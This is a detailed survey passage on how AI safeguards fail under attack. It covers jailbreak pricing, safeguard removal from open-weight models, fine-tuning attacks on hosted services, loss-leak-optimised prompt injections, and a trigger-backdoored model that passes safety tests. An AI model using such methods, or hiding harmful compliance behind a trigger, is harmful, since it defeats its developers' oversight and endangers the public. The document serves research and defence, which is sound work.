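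Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this, so AISI and CAISI didn't need to jailbreak it. They tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. The network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and Kimi K3's one success suggests that it could break into small, poorly defended companies if someone gave it a way into the network. But the simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms had no consequences for the attacker. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a separate evaluation, found that the model handled long attacks more reliably than earlier open-weight models, but that some of its research into vulnerabilities ended without a confirmed effect.

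Refusals were hardly an obstacle to hacking with these models. Kimi K3 attempted the attacks without modification, and the reviews of DeepSeek's and GLM's runs found no refusals either. The models' ability was the limit, and removing refusals doesn't reliably improve it. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nearly all direct requests about chemical and biological weapons. A bypass therefore changes what an attacker gets in those areas, though there is much less evidence that the answers are accurate.

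Running the largest models also takes powerful hardware. Moonshot AI's public download page for Kimi-K3.1-Pro lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, they fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, more than two servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each can hold. One such server was enough to run the smaller DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Zabihi and Pelaseyed's tests. Hadley calls size a logistics barrier and not a safety property, because one group with the hardware could remove a large model's safeguards and sell access to everyone else, who would then need only an account.

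### Defences built into the weights

Anyone who runs the weights can leave out a separate classifier, so a lasting defence has to be part of the model. One such defence, tamper-resistant training, is meant to make the safeguards survive later fine-tuning. A related approach makes the model lose its general abilities if someone fine-tunes it on harmful data.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026) tested one defence of each type without fine-tuning the models. Refusal removal and prefilling succeeded on 16% to 96% of requests, depending on the model and the set of questions. The defences made it harder to teach the model harmful things, but much of the harmful knowledge remained, and the attacker only had to extract it. Young cites a similar result for Llama 3.1 8B. When the attacker could pick the best of 96 simple edits, 79%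 to 98% of attacks succeeded despite defences against fine-tuning, compared with 99% on the undefended model.

Defences aimed at refusal removal do better against the attack they were built for. One plants false directions in the model to distort the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction. In another experiment that Young reviews, this defence cut an attack's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%. It may work less well against newer methods that don't estimate a direction. Such claims are hard to compare because, as *TamperBench* (2026) notes, papers use different attacks, threat models and measures of success. *TamperBench* offers a common set of nine tampering attacks and reports results for them on 21 open-weight models.

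A more unusual defence lets the attacker remove the refusals, but has the model answer most hazardous questions with plausible falsehoods. A judge that checks only for compliance would count the attack as successful, even though the instructions wouldn't work.

Another defence is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has little to recover. In the best-known experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models performed much worse on this subject but no worse on unrelated tasks. They also resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over ten times as much as earlier defences could withstand.

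That is a strong result by the standards of this field, but the attack still needed little computation. Training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes roughly nine hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, assuming the chip runs at 40% of its peak speed. Finding that much relevant text is probably harder. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool, so filtering protects least against an attacker who already has the right documents.

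Moonshot tried something similar for hacking, with a much larger model. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding skills. Its stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's unpublished in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

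| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Without them, the model would have scored 57 points higher than Kimi K3, and they removed only about a sixth of that lead. An attacker who switches from Kimi K3 therefore still gets a far better tool. But DeepSeek's rival model, which was also open-weight, scored higher, so by this test the release did not give people a more capable model than they could already download.

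The cuts probably did so little for two reasons. First, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training, so it probably retained whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking from its original data. Second, exploiting software largely takes programming skill and persistence, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Facts about a particular pathogen are easier to leave out without hurting the rest of the model.

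An outside test supports this reading. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier one, though neither completed the hardest. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026 and Anthropic has since released a successor, so Moonshot can still say that it didn't extend the absolute frontier. But a few months after Mythos 5 came out, Moonshot released for public download abilities that closed providers had kept behind accounts and classifiers.

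Further fine-tuning might restore what the cuts removed. The missing data added 9.5 points in Moonshot's uncut version, and nothing in the released weights prevents someone else from adding such data. No one seems to have published an attempt. The closest evidence is the chemistry experiment with Llama 3.3 70B in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, where researchers went on to fine-tune the stripped model on answers from a model with safeguards. The resulting gain was up to ten times as large as the loss from stripping, so the fine-tuning had added skill that the original Llama lacked. Repeating this with Kimi K3.1 Pro would take hardware that can train a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, and training needs considerably more memory than running the model.

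## Experiments on fine-tuning services

Training a model with trillions of parameters takes hardware that few attackers own. A fine-tuning service removes that obstacle, because the customer supplies only examples and the provider's computers do the training. Providers built these services for businesses that want, for example, a support assistant that writes in the company's style, but a customer can also use them to weaken a model's refusals.

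### From upload to deployment

Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* sets out the steps for Foundry, the company's platform for building with AI models. The customer picks a base model and uploads a file of example conversations, each ending with the answer the model should give. The service then looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights $\theta$ that makes those answers more probable, by minimising

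$$-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p\,(a_i \mid u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

Here $u_i$ is the prompt in example $i$, $a_i$ is the answer the customer wants, and $m$ is the number of examples. The customer doesn't see $\theta$ or $\Delta\theta$, but decides what the change will do by choosing every prompt and answer.

Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix instead of adjusting every weight separately. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192, the thin matrices in a rank-16 correction contain about 262,000 numbers, compared with 67 million in the large one. The customer can watch the loss, which is the quantity in the formula, during training and afterwards calls the tuned model like any other.

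Fine-tuning services let customers make lasting changes to how a model behaves, which is one of the main powers of someone who holds the weights. But customers can't read the model's internal activity, run it on their own machines, or keep it after the provider retires it. OpenAI will retire tuned versions of GPT-4.1 in January 2027.

Because everything happens on the provider's machines, the provider can check at four points.

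| Point | What the provider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Restrict who may start a job | Microsoft offers GPT-5 tuning by invitation only |
| Data | Screen the examples before training | Microsoft stops the job if it finds too much harmful content |
| Trained model | Test the model before the customer can use it | Microsoft blocks deployment if the model does badly in simulated conversations |
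| Live traffic | Filter answers, keep logs, close accounts | Google can log a tuned model's use and cut off the customer |

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, an older guide to tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4, describes the two middle checks. Both look for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, at thresholds that customers can't change. Help with hacking or chemical weapons has no category of its own, so it is unclear how well these checks cover the misuse that worries governments most. Microsoft keeps only the final verdict from the evaluation, which protects the customer's private data but leaves less evidence for anyone who later investigates a tuned model.

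### The 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) attacked OpenAI's fine-tuning service soon after it opened for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They could choose only the training data and the number of passes through it. They trained the model on a few harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then sent it 330 different harmful requests from 11 prohibited categories. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harm.

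The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and an open model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary questions and answers. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got an answer with the highest rating, before and after fine-tuning.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
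| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting rates differ because each data set came with its own standing instructions to the model.)

The fine-tuning job with ten examples cost less than $0.20. Ten is also Microsoft's minimum for a job, and Microsoft tells customers that so few examples won't noticeably influence the model. That may be true for teaching a new skill, but ten examples were enough to stop GPT-3.5 Turbo from refusing, which required no new skill.

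Fine-tuning on harmless data had a smaller effect, but it can weaken a model's safety training without any attacker. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that tunes a model into a tutor for high-school students and relies on the original safety training, without noticing that some of it has been lost. They suggest that the model may forget part of its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be more helpful may make it less likely to refuse. Screening the data can't prevent this, because the data contains nothing harmful.

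OpenAI's screening stopped none of the fine-tuning jobs. The GPT-4 judge gave all 100 harmful examples the highest harm rating, so a much stricter screen was already possible in 2023. Researchers have since got harmful training data past stricter screening.

Qi and colleagues also tried two defences that don't depend on recognising bad data. One was to add examples of refusals to the customer's file, which a provider can do without asking. When they added 100 of these to the 100 harmful examples, the rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. With Alpaca, the rate fell from 31.8% to about 20%.

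The other defence was to test the model after training. To see whether a customer could fool such a test, the researchers trained a model to comply mainly when a request contained a secret trigger. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 63.3% of requests with the trigger but only 4.2% without it, so an ordinary safety test would have found little wrong with the model. A filter on live traffic has an advantage here because it checks the answers the customer actually gets.

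### Tests of newer models in 2025

Researchers at FAR.AI ran similar attacks on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest models that customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could fine-tune at the time (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, *Illusory Safety*, February 2025). Before tuning, the models refused almost every harmful request, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%, for Gemini. After tuning, all three scored above 80%. The score reflects whether the model answers and how specific and convincing the answer is.

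Providers did not always offer fine-tuning for their strongest models. Anthropic let customers fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of its generation, but not the much more capable models it was already selling.

The full study, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), followed in July. It added GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash and again reported nearly the highest possible harmfulness scores. A job on a closed model cost $50 on average and ran for one and a half to four hours. For GPT-4.1, the researchers' own work took ten minutes. OpenAI and Amazon, which hosted Claude 3 Haiku, screened the training data, but Google's Vertex AI platform did not.

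The attack outperformed the jailbreaks that use only prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, several strong prompt-based methods scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models, while the best form of tuning scored 0.8 or more. The attack also did little damage to the models' general knowledge. On a broad multiple-choice exam, three of the four OpenAI models did about as well as before the tuning, and GPT-4.1 mini did noticeably worse. The study didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, and it tested only questions and answers, not agents that carry out tasks.

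Murphy and colleagues conclude that anyone who releases a fine-tunable model also releases its "evil twin", a version that is just as capable and willing to help with any crime. This is a fair description of downloadable weights but too strong for a hosted service, where the provider can still read and block the model's answers. *Illusory Safety* noted that a simple filter on the answers would have stopped its attacks on all three closed models. This implies that none of the three services had an effective filter in early 2025. The paper added that no known method guarantees safety against more sophisticated attacks.

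### Loss values as a leak

An attacker can also exploit a fine-tuning service without using the tuned model. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used the loss values that Google's service reported during training to improve prompt injections against the ordinary Gemini models that other people used.

For a single example, this loss is the same quantity that GCG minimises. In the case from the first section, a training example with the answer "Sydney" would have a loss of 2.19. If training changes the model only slightly, the reported loss still describes the original model. The service therefore revealed much the same information as an API that returns log-probabilities. The earlier comparison with GCG suggests that a search can use the loss instead of gradients.

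The researchers started from 40 injections that people had written for a public benchmark and searched for extra text that would make each one work better. They also ran the same search with random numbers in place of the loss values, to see how much the leaked values contributed.

| Version of the injections | Success on Gemini 1.0 Pro | Success on Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| As people wrote them | 42.5% | 27.5% |
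| With extra text from the search using random numbers | 61.3% | 43.8% |
| With extra text from the search using loss values | 82.0% | 65.3% |

The loss values added about 21 percentage points to the attack's success rate on each model, and nearly half of the total improvement came from trying many variations and keeping the best. The attack worked poorly for some purposes, such as sending a user to a fake password-reset page, where injections succeeded only about 10% to 20% of the time.

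Google didn't charge for tuning at the time, and all the attacks together cost less than $10. But each injection took about 15 hours of training jobs on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Google learned of the attack in November 2024 and changed the service in April 2025. It ruled out very small training steps and required at least four examples per batch, so that customers could no longer match a loss value to a single input. Labunets and colleagues point out that such limits also restrict honest developers, who use the same settings to tune their models well. Microsoft also shows customers the loss at each step and lets them set the batch size and learning rate. But the researchers tested only Google's service, so their results don't show whether the attack would have worked elsewhere.

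### What customers can fine-tune in late 2026

Few recent closed models are open to tuning.

| Service | Closed models | Who can start a job |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Older models such as GPT-4.1 | Existing customers who still use a tuned model, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini | Azure customers, with limits for GPT-4o |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-5 | Invited customers |
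| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google Cloud customers |

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, which will soon have few models left to tune, and it gave no reason in its timeline for the closure. Microsoft is supporting fine-tuning for some of the same models for longer. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, davevoutila (2026) told current customers that they could continue to train both models.

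The most recent OpenAI model on Microsoft's list is GPT-5, from August 2025, which OpenAI will remove from its own API on 11 December 2026. Microsoft offers it only for *reinforcement fine-tuning*, in which the customer supplies prompts and a way of scoring answers, and the model learns to score higher. None of the experiments above tested this method. Customers can also use Foundry to tune open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 70B, but anyone can download those and tune them elsewhere.

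Gemini 3.8 Flash appears to be the newest closed model that ordinary customers can fine-tune. It is unclear whether Anthropic or Amazon still offers fine-tuning for any Claude model.

The identity checks are mostly light. Apart from the invitation for GPT-5, Microsoft requires an Azure subscription and a particular role to deploy a tuned model. The customer's own organisation assigns that role, so it limits which employees can deploy a model but doesn't help Microsoft judge the customer's intentions. OpenAI can at least review its remaining customers' tuning history. In 2025 Labunets and colleagues noted that most providers let anyone sign up as a developer, and that an attacker could spread the work over several trial accounts. It is not clear whether Google requires more than a cloud account before it tunes Gemini 3.8 Flash.

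It is also hard to establish whether safeguard classifiers still screen a customised model. Tuning changes the model but not a separate classifier, so a provider that filters the base model's answers could filter the tuned model's too. Microsoft describes the checks it runs before deployment in some detail but tells customers to use the tuned model like any other, which leaves it unclear whether Microsoft screens live traffic. Google can log a tuned model's use, but that does not show that it blocks harmful answers. The best public evidence is still from early 2025, when FAR.AI found that the filters were missing or ineffective.

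### How realistic the attack is

If a service accepts the fine-tuning job, the attacker needs only an ordinary developer account and perhaps $50. Once the model has changed, the attacker doesn't need a new jailbreak for each request. Few of the attacks in the earlier sections achieve such strong results on closed models with so little access.

The attack can be used only on models that the provider lets customers fine-tune. Results from a tuned GPT-4.1 don't show whether the same customer could get help from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. An attacker who wants a capable model without refusals could use a downloadable model instead, and some of these are much newer than GPT-4.1. The fine-tuning service is more attractive to someone who lacks the hardware for a large open model, or who wants something that only the closed model does well.

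The count by Zhou and colleagues suggests that researchers have paid much less attention to fine-tuning services than to prompts. It included only one defence against a fine-tuning customer, and the developers of that defence had not tested it on a production service or against an adaptive attack. All the experiments described here predate Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model for which such evidence now matters most.

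## Tests of deployed safeguards with a fixed budget

Someone who can neither download a model nor fine-tune it can still send it text and read the replies. Some attackers use a second model to read each refusal and rewrite the request, as PAIR and TAP do. In the study of twelve defences described earlier, this kind of search was allowed up to 800 queries per scenario. Other attackers run a program that keeps sending prompts until one gets through. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts before getting a recipe for a lethal mixture.

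Attackers can also spread a request over a long conversation, which uses one query per turn. A model that resists single-message attacks may not resist these. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, found that the success rates of single-message and conversational attacks on the same model could differ by as much as 55 percentage points, and that either rate could be the higher one.

The number of queries an attack needs depends on the target as well as the method, so recent tests of live systems often report how much money or working time it takes to break them.

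### From success rates to prices

If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, an attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average. The expected cost is

$$E = \frac{c}{p}$$

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that one attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 the estimate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, so one success would take about 71 attempts on average for Astra and 18 for Neon. At 2.4 cents per attempt, the price of a short exchange in the first section's example, that would cost $1.71 for Astra and $0.42 for Neon. These costs cover one answer to one request and assume that every request succeeds at the same rate, though some may never succeed.

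When every attempt fails, the tester can only put a limit on $p$. The chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds roughly $3/n$. After 300 failures, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. Putting $3/n$ into the cost formula gives

$$E > \frac{cn}{3}$$

The tester spent $cn$, and a test that finds no break supports a minimum average cost per break of only a third of that. To show that a break costs at least $14,000 on average, a tester paying 2.4 cents per attempt would need 1.75 million failures with no successes, which would cost $42,000. The result would cover only the kind of attack tested, and a lucky attacker could pay far less than the average.

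### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four closed models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. For this comparison, described in *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online communities. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Some of the techniques involve setting the developer's standing instructions or inventing earlier turns of a conversation, which an API allows but a consumer chat window doesn't.

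The researchers wrote 72 harmful requests for each of five domains. They first tried every attack on eight requests per domain, which took 240,000 prompts across the four models. If an attack worked on at least half of a domain's eight requests, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests (75%).

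| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of one, in any domain | $58 | $278 | over $14,000 | over $14,000 |
| Cost for chemical weapons | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cost for biological weapons | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
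| Cost for radiological and nuclear weapons | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cost for explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cost for cyberattacks | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The $58 comes from applying the cost formula to whole attacks instead of single attempts. About one random attack in 16 was universal against Grok 4.5, and testing each cost about $3.65. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the public announcement, describes the $58 attack as working in every domain, but the technical report requires success in only one. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models.

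The announcement also gives a cost of $24 for cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, while the table gives $206. The lower figure seems to be the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The higher figure is Timm and colleagues' estimate of what an attacker would pay to find and confirm a first jailbreak, with an allowance for near-duplicates. They assume the attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than four, and tests the rest on about 100 more, which is enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 75% of the time from one that works 85% of the time.

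The $14,200 minimum is less reliable than the other prices. It is the same wherever the search found nothing, so it can't be used to tell whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger. It also stays the same if an attacker skips the quick check and runs every candidate on the full 103 requests. For Grok and Gemini, the quick check made jailbreaks between five and eleven times cheaper. By the report's formula, it should lower the minimum too, perhaps to as little as $1,100, because most candidates would need only eight requests. The gap between the models would still be large, but closer to twentyfold than to the "over a hundredfold" in the announcement.

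The judge's errors may partly explain the result for biology. The judge counted an answer as a success only if three automated evaluators, all using GPT-5.4 mini, agreed that it was compliant, relevant and detailed enough. When the researchers checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the judge had wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real successes. In biology it missed a third. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, even an attack that worked on all 72 requests would score only 67%, below the 75% bar. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, because the judge recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks by the expert on the older Grok 4.3. The expert found none on Grok 4.5, so the newer model's defences in biology are probably better.

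According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted Fable 5 on 12 June because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and Anthropic made it available again on 1 July after fixing the problem. FAR.AI tested it in the week of 13 July, so the zero comes from a model whose developer had recently had a strong reason to look for such weaknesses.

FAR.AI's test used only attacks that were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out all methods that adapt to a model's replies, because these searches cost too much to run across so many attacks and requests. They say such methods can work especially well against the best-defended models. PAIR is one of the excluded methods, so the leaderboard has no price for one of the main attacks available to someone with a chat window.

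### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards with people who adapt their attacks. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had examined. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the older one, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public jailbreak for biological misuse. On the newer one, this took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

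The improvement applied mainly to the subjects that companies had worked hardest to protect. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), written by the leader of AISI's red team, compares five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. Across the models in a public attack competition, scores on difficult science questions explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

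In 2026, testers could still break some safeguards within hours. The Decoder reported that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. For GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI fixed the reported attacks, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

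FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This is compatible with AISI's results, because OpenAI had changed the safeguards between the tests and AISI's experts could adapt their attacks, while FAR.AI's program couldn't. If an expert costs $200 an hour, six hours cost $1,200, far below the leaderboard's minimum of $14,000. That minimum is the cost of finding a jailbreak with FAR.AI's random search, and an expert may have a cheaper method.

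The time AISI took isn't a direct measure of the time an outsider would need, either. In an earlier collaboration on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the model without some of its guardrails, internal policy guidance, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some of its defences and enforcement so that testers could attack one part at a time. This is a sensible way to find as many flaws as possible in a few weeks, but an ordinary customer would see only a blocked answer and might lose their account. It is unknown how much longer an equally skilled outsider would need. AISI expects a novice to take far longer.

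Developers search for jailbreaks on a much larger scale than these testers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports more than 700,000 GPU hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) of automated search for universal jailbreaks. Even at an assumed $1 per hour, that would cost more than 50 times the leaderboard's $14,000. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) also doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 to $50,000. Anyone who found one for $14,000 could profit, but the programme is private, so an attacker who isn't invited can't claim the reward.

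### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed results on a single type of defence. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced two safeguard classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called the "constitution".

Later testers got around this pair of classifiers. Some scattered a harmful request through harmless text. Others had the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier, which didn't have access to the question, would not flag it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the question. To save compute, they added a first check by a classifier that uses less of it and selects which conversations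 the exchange classifier reads. In the newest version, a small probe on the model's internal activity does this first check.

Anthropic paid people to attack each version. They had to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

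| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Strategies that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Newest version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The rate of serious vulnerabilities fell from one in 53,000 attempts to one in 198,000, but the second figure rests on a single case. If the newest version were no better than the original pair, its testers would have found about four on average, and there would still be a 12% chance of finding one or none. The absence of a strategy that worked on all eight questions is weaker evidence still. At the original rate of four in 695,000, a run of 198,000 attempts would produce none about a third of the time. (Both calculations treat attempts as independent, although one person's attempts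 usually build on each other.)

A better argument for the newest version is that it is at least as robust in these tests and needs only 3.5% of the original pair's computing power. In a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it also flagged only one request in 2,000. Both matter because expensive filters and frequent false alarms give companies a reason to switch protection off.

According to a footnote, the zero for the two-stage version has an exception, because expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for that version with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems". FAR.AI's leaderboard excludes the technique because it adapts to the target.

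### Missing costs and doubtful successes

FAR.AI's prices cover only tokens, for an attacker who already has the toolkit. Timm and colleagues therefore present them as a comparison between models, not as what a real attacker would pay. The prices also leave out the accounts an attacker would lose. Even on Grok 4.5, where the search is cheap, there is one universal jailbreak per 16 random attacks. Each attack takes 40 requests, so the search involves 640 harmful requests before any confirmation. If the provider closed each account after 100 harmful requests, the attacker would need seven accounts.

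For a well-defended model, closing accounts matters much more. Finding one serious vulnerability in the newest Constitutional Classifiers took 198,000 attempts. With the same limit of 100 attempts per account, an attacker would need about 2,000 accounts, and obtaining them might cost more than the tokens. Anthropic's testers worked in a bounty programme and didn't have to hide. Published tests rarely measure how many attempts an unregistered attacker can make before a provider intervenes, though for closed models that number may determine whether an attack is practical.

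Skilled attackers can find universal attacks on a smaller budget. The attacks FAR.AI's expert chose were universal 77% of the time against Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% for random attacks. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 46% and 1.8%. The expert hadn't tailored the attacks to either model.

A successful attack may also be less useful than it seems. FAR.AI's judge required specific, relevant detail and was more likely to miss a success than to report a false one, but nobody checked whether the answers were correct. The staff who labelled the 600 answers weren't experts in the weapons concerned. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks on the original classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%, respectively. An attacker who got instructions this way would have to expect many errors.

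That loss may be shrinking. Timm and colleagues cite research from 2026 which found that it disappears as models become more capable. AISI reports that its universal jailbreaks extract answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Penligent reports that the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks also seemed to preserve the model's scores on public hacking tests.

Success rates can also depend on settings that have nothing to do with safety. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* changed only the standing instructions given to Llama-2-7B, asking it to adopt a personality. This raised the success rate of one attack, which uses log-probabilities, from 2% to 58%, but raised PAIR's by only 4 points. Everyday role prompts that people share online changed a success rate of 14% by between −10 and +50 points. A company that builds a product on someone else's model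 usually writes its own standing instructions, so it can't assume that a published rate applies to its product.

Testers who count different things can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Franco (2026) ran four families of automated attack against Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, with 7,826 harmful goals and hundreds of thousands of attempts. Three judge models reviewed every apparent success. Franco counted successes on individual goals and concluded that even the best-tested models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in either model, but its definition required one attack to work on three quarters of a domain. Many attacks can therefore succeed on individual goals without any of them being universal.

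In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, similar to the one security teams use for software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale considers how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's capabilities, how widely it works, and how easy it is to use. A success rate mostly measures how widely an attack works. FAR.AI's prices also measure the effort of finding a jailbreak, which is part of ease of use, but not how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's capabilities.

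Attackers can also choose their target. Someone who can't get help with explosives from Fable 5 can spend $164 on Grok 4.5 instead, or use DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on which Struppek and colleagues' attacks succeeded almost every time and took little skill. The price that matters to that person is that of the cheapest model good enough for the task. Strong safeguards on one model matter when less protected models can't do the task. AISI argues that good defences on the most capable models still gain time, because months may pass before a poorly defended model can do the same things.

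## Observed campaigns to copy models through ordinary access

The time that strong safeguards gain depends partly on how quickly other developers can copy the protected model. The usual method is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that developers often do this with permission, for example to make smaller versions of their own models. Adversarial distillation, which the teacher's owner forbids, requires only text access, but it takes many queries and therefore many accounts.

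### What imitation achieved in 2023

In 2023, copying a model through ordinary access looked like a weak threat. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande et al. (2023) trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Human raters found the trained models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's. But on automatic tests of skills that the training data hardly covered, these models closed little or none of the original models' gap with ChatGPT. They had picked up ChatGPT's style without its factual accuracy, and the raters often missed the difference.

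Gudibande and co-workers thought that closing the gap would take either an unmanageably large amount of imitation data or a much better starting model. The companies accused in 2026 had both. Moonshot builds models with trillions of parameters, and Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens of output, that would be 13 billion tokens, almost 90 times the largest data set Gudibande and co-workers used in their 2023 experiments.

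### Why reasoning and tool use teach more

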